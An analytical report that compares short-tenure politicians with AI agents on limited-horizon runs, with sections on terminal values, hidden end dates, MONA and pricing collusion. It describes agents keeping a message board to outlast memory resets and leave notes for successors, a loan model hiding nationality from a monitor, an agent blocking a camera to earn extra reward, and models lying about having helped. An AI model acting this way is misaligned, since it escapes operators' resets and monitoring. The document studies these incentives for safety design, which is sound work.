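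The same arrangement protected the agents against losing their memory. Sometimes a technical fault returned an agent's working environment and memory to an earlier state, but the board kept everything. Agents began to store copies of their notes there, and one found messages that it had written but couldn't remember sending.

OpenAI had already erased an earlier message board, though not for this purpose, when it replaced the affected system with a fresh copy after the outage of 4 July. New test runs began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The new board outlasted most of the agents that built it. After 13 July a later group of agents found it, read it and adopted the method the first group had devised for signing its messages.

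## How far does the comparison with short-tenure officeholders hold?

Officials with short terms may have too little time to benefit from what they start, no chance of re-election to lose, and too few years in office to build corrupt ties. Having too little time to benefit mainly discourages effort, while having too little time to build corrupt ties should reduce corruption. People who say that short tenure leads to plunder are usually thinking of officials who have no re-election to lose. Economists can partly separate these causes because some laws and lotteries have changed one without changing the others much.

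### Mayors with no election to lose

Brazilian mayors may serve at most two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to each for about a week to check how it had spent federal money since 2001. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports on 476 municipalities, 270 with first-term mayors and 206 with second-term mayors. They added up the money lost to rigged contracts, overpriced purchases and theft. One town posted its calls for bids to supply school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

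First-term mayors lost 5.5% of the audited money to corruption and second-term mayors lost 7.4%, a difference that Ferraz and Finan put at 27%. Both groups served the same four-year term, so the time left in the current term can't explain the gap. But second-term mayors may have been more corrupt for other reasons, such as experience or the kind of town that re-elects its mayor, so Ferraz and Finan made several narrower comparisons.

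| Comparison | Extra share of money lost under second-term mayors |
|---|---|
| All mayors, no adjustments | 1.9 percentage points |
| All mayors, adjusted for the mayor, the town, the state and the audit round | 2.7 |
| Towns where the incumbent ran again, adjusted for the margin of victory | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| First-term mayors who later won re-election | 4.0 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 |

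The margin of victory matters because chance largely decides a very close election, so towns that narrowly kept their mayor should resemble those that narrowly replaced him. These estimates are imprecise, and the lowest is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ferraz and Finan also acknowledge they can't fully rule out that mayors learn to be corrupt over time.

They explain the gap with a simple model. A corrupt mayor has a chance to gain r now, but voters will remove him if he takes it. If he refrains, he wins a second term, in which he expects an average corrupt gain of μ and enjoys holding office, which is worth E to him. With a discount factor of δ for the next term, he takes the money only if

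r > δ(μ + E)

If μ is 50, E is 30 and δ is 0.9, the officeholder turns down anything up to 72. In his last term he has no chance of re-election to lose, so he takes whatever is on offer.

Voters can enforce this restraint only if they notice the corruption. First-term mayors did no better than second-term mayors on violations that voters rarely see or care about, such as inviting too few bids for a project that the town still received. Corruption among first-term and second-term mayors differed by 9 percentage points in towns without local media but only slightly in towns with local media.

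For an AI agent, the equivalent of re-election is an operator deciding whether to run the same model again after seeing how it behaved. The prospect of another run can restrain the agent only if its objective counts later runs. An on-episode reward seeker gives later runs no weight, so δ is zero and every run is like a last term. A model that cares about its later runs is more like a first-term mayor. That concern gives it a reason to avoid the faults its operator checks for, but not other faults.

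### Legislators who drew a short term

Having little time to benefit from an investment is different from having no re-election to lose. Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, studied two occasions when Argentina filled a whole chamber of Congress at once and drew lots for the length of each member's first term. Members of the lower house got two or four years in 1984, and senators got two, four or six years in 2001. Neither chamber had term limits, so everyone could seek re-election.

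Argentine legislators with short terms put in less effort than those with longer terms, the opposite of what we would expect if facing voters soon made politicians work harder. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised studies, gives the results for the first two years. Effort was 0.21 standard deviations higher among lower-house members with longer terms, and 0.46 higher among senators with longer terms. Committee attendance in the lower house was 50.8% among members with short terms and 6.3 percentage points higher among those with longer terms. Members with four-year terms also got nearly twice as many of their own bills passed.

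Campaigning doesn't seem to explain the difference. Senators with six-year terms did more than those with four-year terms while neither group was campaigning. In the lower house, the gap didn't widen in the second year, when members with short terms had an election coming. Longer terms also raised effort more among politicians in competitive seats than among those in safe ones, who could expect to stay whatever their term length. Dal Bó and Rossi attribute the results to an "investment payback logic", in which people work less on projects whose benefits may arrive after they have left.

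This part of the human evidence supports the no-stake thesis, because acquiring control is also an investment with a delayed benefit. But a short term also weakens the incentive to make useful investments. A coding agent that will run for an hour has little reason to write documentation that will save time next week, unless it is rewarded for the documentation now. The study measured effort, not corruption, so it doesn't show whether legislators with short terms also took more for themselves.

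The comparison is weaker for effort. A legislator who skips a committee meeting gains free time, but an agent has a reason to skip a task only if its objective penalises using time or computing power, or if something else would earn more reward.

### Mayors who have time to find the right contractor

An official who leaves early has less time to arrange corrupt deals. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) examined public works auctions in Italian municipalities between 2000 and 2005. Firms bid by offering a percentage discount on a maximum price set by an engineer, so a smaller discount means a higher cost to the municipality.

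The study first compared towns where an incumbent mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the incumbent narrowly lost. An extra term reduced the number of bidders by 11.5% and the winning bidder's discount by 5.7%. The added cost was small, about €3,400 on an average contract of €540,000, but the largest share of contracts going to a single firm rose by about a quarter.

In these close elections, only 22 of the 1,553 second-term mayors could run again, so long tenure nearly always came with a ban on seeking another term. A second comparison better separates tenure from the ban. A law of March 1993 limited mayors to two terms but didn't count terms that had begun earlier, so mayors first elected shortly before the law could serve one more term than those first elected shortly after it. Most of the second-term and third-term mayors in this sample couldn't run again, so they differed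 in how long they had served but had much the same future in office. An extra term reduced the number of bidders by 16.7% and the discount by 9.9%, and it raised the largest firm's share by 36.7%.

Coviello and Gagliarducci think mayors and contractors need time to form corrupt relationships, though they have no direct evidence of misconduct. Experienced mayors might instead pay more for contractors they know are reliable. But projects finished about a month later for each extra term a mayor had served, which counts against that explanation.

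The Italian results also complicate the Brazilian ones. At a given length of tenure, mayors who couldn't run again attracted about 10% more bidders, and local firms won less often. Coviello and Gagliarducci suggest that these mayors still had careers to protect, since 46% of them later won another post in the same municipality, such as city councillor. In Brazil, only 12% of second-term mayors were elected mayor again in 2008, and 9% ran for higher office. This difference fits the idea that officials become less careful in a last term only when their behavior affects little that they value. But the two studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

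In the model, a corrupt mayor meets one bidder at random each term and can make a deal only if that bidder is also corrupt. If one bidder in five is corrupt, the chance that the mayor has found a partner is 20% after one term, 36% after two and 49% after three. Replacing the mayor resets the chance to 20%.

Replacing an AI agent may not prevent lasting corrupt ties. Clearing its memory removes what it knows about a supplier, but the supplier still remembers how the agent responded. A supplier who finds a message that persuades the agent to approve an inflated invoice can send the same message to a replacement with the same weights, instead of searching for a new corrupt partner. Agents can also leave information for their successors, as the agents on the message board did in the Hugging Face incident. Short runs therefore prevent lasting ties only if the operator also controls what passes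 from one run to the next, and even then an outsider may be able to exploit a weakness that all the copies share.

### Two kinds of corruption that respond differently to time

An official who expects to leave soon may steal more but be less able to collect bribes. *Instability and the Incentives for Corruption* (Campante, Chor and Do, 2008) models both effects. An incumbent controls a stock of public resources and has a probability α of staying in power for another period. He can steal from the stock or sell licences to firms for bribes. Whatever he leaves in the stock grows, much as in the harvesting model.

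When an officeholder is unlikely to stay in office, he steals now because he may not be there to collect later. Firms won't pay him much, since a licence loses its value if he loses office. When he is likely to stay, he has reason to let the stock grow, but firms pay well for his favours. If he can extract enough from them, total corruption is high when he is very insecure, falls as he becomes safer, and then rises again.

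Campante and colleagues find the same U-shape across countries when they compare corruption ratings with how long leaders and ruling parties have typically stayed in power. Ferraz and Finan criticise such ratings because they measure people's impressions of corruption. Campante and colleagues also cite a study of Mexican states that used firms' own reports of corruption and found a U-shape in the number of years a governor had left. The Mexican study is the closest human evidence to an agent that knows how many steps it has left, though a governor's remaining years also affect how much firms will pay him.

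The Ottoman Empire sold private contractors the right to collect taxes, an arrangement called tax farming. *Osmanlı malikâne düzeninin hukuki temelleri*, a Turkish study of the system's legal foundations, describes how an edict of 1695 introduced lifetime contracts, which let holders treat the revenue almost as their own property. By Olson's reasoning about bandits, a collector with a lifetime contract should be more careful not to ruin the people he taxes than one with a short contract.

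According to *The transformation of the Ottoman fiscal regime* (Ursinus 2012), the lifetime contracts apparently helped the treasury balance its budget as long as the empire avoided major wars. However, a healthier treasury doesn't show that collectors took less from taxpayers. The wider economy was also recovering and expanding from the early eighteenth century to the 1770s, according to *Institutional Change and the Longevity of the Ottoman Empire, 1500–1800* (Pamuk 2004). *Malikana* (Suceska) argues that the contracts strengthened provincial elites and contributed to disorder in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The case illustrates how longer tenure can help someone accumulate power, but it is weak evidence that longer tenure reduces extraction.

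### Taking something to enjoy afterwards

An official who embezzles money in his last week can spend it for the rest of his life, but he also risks prosecution. Suppose he could take 100 and prosecution would cost him 200. Taking the money gains him 40 on average if the chance of prosecution is 30%, but loses him 20 on average if the chance is 60%.

An agent whose objective ends with its run gives no weight to later enjoyment or later punishment, so it lacks both the official's usual motive for taking things and one of the usual deterrents. If its reward is the balance of an account at the end of the run, it gains by taking the 100 even if discovery the next day is certain. If its reward is for repairing a fault, the 100 is useful only if it helps with the repair. Whether the agent is more or less dangerous than the official therefore depends on what earns it reward before it stops.

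In the model by Campante and colleagues, an incumbent who loses power receives nothing in any later period. He still steals, because stolen money counts as income when he takes it. The model therefore describes an agent rewarded for the account balance much better than one rewarded for the repair.

Drexler's mimicry channel would allow a language model to imitate officials who enrich themselves before leaving office, but none of the studies of officeholders can show whether a model would do so.

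### Successors, careers and resets

A mayor's successor is often a rival, so the mayor may be glad to leave an empty treasury, whereas an AI agent's successor is often another copy of the same model. If the agent values its copies' reward, it has reason to leave a shared budget intact, like Olson's king who cares about his heirs. The same motive gives it just as much reason to leave a stolen password for the next copy.

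People tend to care about their own future without any training, but whether a model cares about its next run depends on what it learned. Sharing weights with that run doesn't guarantee concern for it, since many of Krueger and colleagues' agents defected against their own later selves.

Officials and agents also acquire their habits differently. Politicians arrive in office with a taste for money or status, and elections remove some of the corrupt ones. In Ferraz and Finan's model, if half of all new mayors are honest and 60% of the corrupt ones behave well to win re-election, then 62.5% of re-elected mayors are honest, and the rest are corrupt mayors who behaved well only until they were re-elected. Releasing only models that behave well in tests is a similarly imperfect filter if some models behave well in order to be released.

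Training can also directly shape how an agent behaves at the end of a run. An agent in training may reach its last step many thousands of times, whereas a Brazilian mayor usually reaches the end of a second term once and has to work out what he can get away with. Training reinforces whatever earned reward at that step, so the simulated robot that learned to lunge just before time ran out didn't need to understand why this worked. An agent can therefore learn an end effect more reliably than a politician does, but it may not learn one if taking more at the last step never raised its reward.

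When a mayor steals, the town bears the loss. Users likewise bear the loss when a deployed agent extracts resources, but in training, resetting the environment often undoes the damage.

### Which parts of the comparison carry over

| Feature | Official | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Investments that take time to pay | Worth less when the term is short | Worth less when the horizon is short |
| Being chosen again | Matters to most officials who can run | Matters only if the objective counts later runs |
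| Corrupt ties | Grow with one person's time in office | Can last across short runs through files, or because copies share a weakness |
| Taking things just before the end | Can pay for years of later enjoyment | Pays only if it counts within the run |
| Punishment after the end | Can still reach the official | Deters only if the objective counts it |
| Successor | Often a rival | Often a copy |
| Practice at reaching the end | Rare | Can be very frequent in training |
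| Damage | Stays | Stays in real use, but resets often remove it in training |

The reasoning about investment applies to AI agents with the least adjustment, and the Argentine lotteries are good evidence that people respond to it. It implies that short runs should reduce slow efforts to gain control, along with some work that operators want agents to do. The Brazilian results apply more narrowly, to a model that wants its operator to keep using it. They suggest that such a model would become less careful once it learned that the current run was its last. An agent that gives no weight to later runs would not have this reason to be careful in any run.

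The Italian results give operators a reason to replace agents often, but that reason may not apply to copies of the same model. A new mayor has their own memories and character, while a new copy may be the same decision-maker without the previous copy's notes.

The comparison is weakest for the common idea that officials steal just before they leave office. That idea assumes they can spend the money afterward, and these studies provide little direct evidence for it even among humans. Ferraz and Finan compared whole terms and didn't test whether theft rose in a mayor's final months. Dal Bó and Rossi didn't measure theft, and Coviello and Gagliarducci focused on time already served.

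Researchers can test for this incentive more directly in AI agents than in officials. Economists comparing re-elected mayors with new ones had to consider that the two groups might also differ in ability, experience or the towns they governed. With AI agents, an experimenter can give identical copies of a model different information about when they will end and keep everything else the same.

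## Which design choices weaken the incentive, and what do they cost?

A terminal value, if set high enough, can stop the five-step agent in the harvesting model from stripping its stock at the last step. Each unit the agent leaves becomes 1.1 units for its successor, up to the maximum of 100. If the designer rewards the agent with p for each unit in the regrown stock, leaving a unit earns 1.1p and taking it earns 1, so the agent leaves it if p is at least 0.91. It then takes 9.09 units at its last step, as it did at each of the four before, and its successor starts with a full stock. Twenty such agents in a row harvest 909 units in total, as much as the permanent manager, compared with 136.4 without the terminal value.

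Small errors in the price can matter a lot. The agent takes everything at a price of 0.90 but not at 0.91. Raising the price further to 2 doesn't change its behavior, because the stock can't exceed 100 and the agent gains nothing by leaving more than 90.91. The minimum price, like the earlier threshold for the discount factor, is higher for stocks that grow more slowly, so a designer who overestimates the growth rate may set the price too low.

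Paying the agent only at the handover can also distort its earlier behavior. At the first step, the five-step agent with a discount factor of 0.8 values the final payment at only about 40% of its face value, so a price of 0.91 doesn't stop it from stripping the stock immediately. At a price of 1.52, it takes 38 units at the first step and then harvests nothing while the stock regrows. The stock is full again by the handover but is well below full for most of the run.

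The designer also has to know what to value at the end of the run. An agent rewarded for unspent computing credits may save them by sending a mailing list more messages than its readers will tolerate, if the reward doesn't account for their patience. It could also raise its score by moving credits out of another team's account. Partial-episode bootstrapping lets the agent estimate the terminal value itself, but that estimate covers only the agent's own future reward. Rewarding the wrong things can also create an incentive to build control. The ten-step agent that had no time to benefit from control would start building it if the designer gave a reward of more than 10 for customers, accounts and access at the end of the run.

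### Paying the agent to keep later tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose a terminal value that doesn't require the designer to list every resource. They treat the agent's task as the first of two, with no reset of the environment in between. Nobody knows what the second task will be, so the agent gets credit for how well it could do on a range of possible tasks. Each task is to reach some state of the environment. When outcomes are certain, the payment at the end of the run is

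β × Σ F(i) γ^N(i)

where F(i) is the probability of task i, N(i) is the number of steps it would take from the state the agent leaves, and β is the weight the designer gives to future tasks. A task that has become impossible counts as zero. An agent that breaks a vase therefore loses credit for every later task that needs the vase.

The weight β doesn't have to be large if the damage is easy to avoid. Suppose three in ten possible tasks need the vase, each task would take two steps, and walking around the vase adds two steps to the current task. With γ at 0.99, the detour reduces the reward by about 2%, so a β of about 0.07 is enough to protect the vase. But β can be too large. An agent that collects a coin makes any later task involving that coin impossible, so with a high enough β it would leave the coin. Krakovna and colleagues tried a range of weights and kept the highest that still let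 the agent do its job.

Krakovna and colleagues first rewarded the agent for keeping future tasks possible in a way that gave it a reason to interfere with other people. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Eating the sushi rules out later tasks that involve it, so the agent took the dish off the belt. To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent's final state with the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. The agent gets no reward for keeping a task possible if that task would have become impossible anyway.

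This comparison also matters for the no-stake thesis. Without it, the reward resembles the measure of power that Turner and colleagues use, since both average what an agent could achieve from a state over many goals. A reward meant to prevent damage would then increase as the agent gained control. With the comparison, the agent earns nothing extra for being able to do more than an idle agent could.

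In small grid worlds, the exact version of the method avoided both the damage and the interference, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. In that puzzle, an agent without the method's added reward got all three boxes permanently stuck, while an agent using an approximate version got about one stuck per run. Rewarding the agent for keeping its actions reversible made no difference there, because collecting the coins was itself irreversible and the agent lost that reward whatever it did with the boxes.

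*Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the reward depends on the agent's *own* ability to complete future tasks. An agent that changed the locks and kept the only key would lose no reward, even though everyone else would be locked out. Krakovna and colleagues also give every possible goal state the same probability, which ignores how much people care about each one.

### Hiding the end date

An operator could instead keep the score unchanged and stop telling the agent when its run will end. If the run has the same chance of ending after every step, the agent never reaches a step that it knows is the last. But the chance of ending also works like a discount, so the stock is safe only if that chance is below the one-in-eleven threshold found earlier. The agent preserves the stock for as long as it runs if the chance is 5% per step, but takes everything at the first step if it is 10%.

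The table compares ending rules in the harvesting model and in the earlier example, where control takes ten steps to build and then triples the reward per step. The agent doesn't discount future rewards in either.

| When the run ends | Average length in steps | When the agent strips the stock | Does building control score higher than work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 10, known in advance | 10 | Step 10 | No |
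| 10% chance after each step | 10 | Step 1 | Yes, slightly |
| On a hidden step, drawn evenly from 1 to 20 | 10.5 | Step 11, if it gets there | No |
| After step 20, known in advance | 20 | Step 20 | Yes |
| 5% chance after each step | 20 | Never | Yes |

When runs average ten steps, replacing a known end with a constant chance of ending makes the agent strip the stock nine steps earlier. Drawing the last step evenly from 1 to 20 works better, because half the runs end before the agent has reason to strip the stock. From step 11 onwards, though, the agent knows that at most ten steps remain, and the current step has at least a one in ten chance of being the last.

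Even if termination is rare enough to protect the stock, a hard limit on the length of the run brings back a last step. If an operator combines the 5% chance with a maximum of 40 steps, about 14% of runs reach step 40, where the agent strips the stock. Real agents usually have a limit of this kind, such as a computing budget, and may be able to see how much of it is left.

The 5% rule also makes control worth building. Ordinary work earns 20 on average under that rule, and building control earns about 36.

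Random endings also waste work. If a run has a 5% chance of ending after each step, a job that needs 20 uninterrupted steps has only a 38% chance of being finished. Saving progress for the next run would reduce the waste, but the saved files could also preserve an agent's partial progress toward gaining control.

### Short horizons with a long-sighted overseer

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), keeps the agent's horizon very short and gets foresight from an overseer, which may be a person or another model. After each step, the overseer judges how useful that step is likely to be later on. Training rewards the agent for the immediate result plus this approval, and ignores all later rewards.

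Researchers at Google DeepMind designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence states or rewards after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look promising.

In the harvesting model, an overseer who understands how the stock grows could give approval worth 1.1 for each unit left, up to 90.91 units. Even a one-step agent would then take 9.09 units at every step. This approval is a terminal value applied at each step instead of only at the end. If the overseer doesn't think about the stock, however, a MONA agent empties it at the first step, sooner than an ordinary five-step agent would. But the MONA agent has no reason to start building control unless the overseer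 approves of the individual steps, so MONA should protect better against a slow, hidden build-up of control than against simple overuse.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, two of which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its code scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate set. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on the separate tests.

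In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally but called the same figures worrying when the teacher was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

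The third setting was a grid world in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent can push both boxes in and earn 2. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so blocking the camera increases the total for the run unless it takes 100 or more extra steps. A MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons that were long enough for this were still too short for it to learn to block the camera.

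The approval has to come from the overseer's prediction, not from what happens afterwards. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on results instead. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scored the copy's decision. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because doing so improved the copy's decisions. They warn that a prediction market could fail in a similar way, since traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a good result without telling the overseer why.

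MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear, so designers have to keep each step small enough to judge.

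In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. The Hugging Face intrusion makes that reasoning less convincing. Still, MONA might not have prevented the attack, because it removes one incentive from training and doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave.

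### Records that outlive a dealing

An agent that cheats someone in their last dealing may still lose something if that person tells others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip makes language-model agents more cooperative. In its main game, one agent decides whether to give up an amount c so that another agent gains a larger amount b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't repay the favour. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and the researchers instructed them to maximise their own long-term reward.

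With gossip, each recipient posts a public message about what the donor did. Suppose everyone helps only those who have never refused to help. An agent that refuses saves c now but loses help worth b at the next step, when it is its turn to receive. Helping is worthwhile if γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. If c is 1 and b is 5, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough. It is also stable for every agent to refuse, because none gains by helping others that ignore reputations, so in theory gossip can sustain cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

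The table shows how often agents helped in a game with no fixed end and a γ of 0.99, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

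Gossip had much less effect when agents knew which round was the last. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models then mostly refused to help, even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. Cooperation also generally fell when the researchers lowered the discount factor, especially among the reasoning models. The scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor per run, even when the game was described as infinite, so the models were responding to what they believed about the future.

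A public record therefore restrains an agent by giving it a stake in what happens later. It can't deter an on-episode reward seeker from a theft that others will hear about only after its run. An operator could reward the agent for its reputation at the last step, which would be a terminal value set by other agents' opinions, but the agent would then also gain by manipulating those opinions. Zhu and colleagues tested such manipulation by adding two agents that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. In most cases the honest agents still earned more, because they checked the gossip against their own experience. When donors could report on themselves, some weaker models refused to help and then claimed they had helped.

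Zhu and colleagues warn that such records could also harm privacy and lead a group to exclude someone unfairly. An agent that cares about its reputation has reason to want to last long enough to use it, which is a drawback for operators worried about agents gathering power.

### What Google learned from longer tests

Google's search advertising is an example of how a longer horizon can help in a deployed system. Companies usually test a change by showing it to some users and comparing them with the rest. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that a short test can mislead because more ads bring in more money at first, but users who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore them.

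For example, suppose extra ads raise revenue by 6% immediately, while users' willingness to click falls gradually towards a level 10% lower. If about two thirds of that fall happens in the first 60 days, revenue is up by about 4% after two weeks, back to its original level after about 50 days, and down by about 2% after three months. A team that judged the change on a two-week test would adopt it and use up its users' willingness to click, much as the harvesting agent uses up its stock.

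To measure the slow effect, Google's researchers kept the same users in each group for months and then showed both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the users had learned earlier. The researchers also tracked the change as it happened by comparing the long-term group with users who saw the new version for only a day. These studies led Google to halve the number of ads in its mobile search over about two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the paper on which that account is based, describes the likely business effect of fewer ads more cautiously, as "long-term neutral, or even positive".

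Each study took about three months of treatment, so the researchers had few results to learn from. They used these results to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from immediately available measures of ad quality, and Google then took the predictions into account when optimising its ads. This assigns a terminal value to users' future attention, with the usual limits of such values. It covers users' willingness to click on Google's ads, and the researchers note that experiments of this kind don't capture the effects on advertisers or publishers.

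A longer view doesn't always favour fewer ads, either. Sahni and Zhang (2020) analysed an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of its 3.3 million US users. Judging by their behaviour, users at the margin preferred the version with more advertising, which also sent more visitors to new websites. More ads don't necessarily use up goodwill, so a designer has to measure whether a resource is shrinking before rewarding an agent for protecting it.

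### When patient agents collude

Pricing algorithms show how a longer horizon can hurt people whose interests aren't part of the agents' objectives. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers that repeatedly set prices using Q-learning. The sellers couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate. With a discount factor of 0.95, they learned to charge well above the competitive price and gained over 80% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. If one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised them again.

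A seller has reason to keep its price high only if it cares about the price war that would follow a cut. As Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor, the profit gain fell steadily, reaching 16% at 0.35. Part of that 16% may reflect the sellers' limited choice of prices. Below 0.35, the gain rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to a change in how quickly the algorithms learned. Sellers that couldn't remember earlier prices also made only modest gains, because they couldn't punish a price cut. Memory can therefore help agents cooperate against their customers, just as gossip helped the language models cooperate with each other.

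These algorithms were simple and slow, typically needing hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds a less simple relationship between horizon and pricing. Its Q-learning sellers could see whether demand was high or low. Patient sellers charged more when demand was high, while impatient ones charged more when it was low. The sellers again earned more than they would have under competition. Shortening the horizon may therefore change when customers overpay without ending collusion.

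A company that shortened its pricing agent's horizon to discourage collusion would also give the agent less reason to protect customers' goodwill. It could offset this by rewarding the agent for the goodwill that remains at the end of the horizon, but it would have to measure goodwill separately from the profits of collusion, since customers who keep buying because every seller charges the same high price would look loyal in the sales figures.
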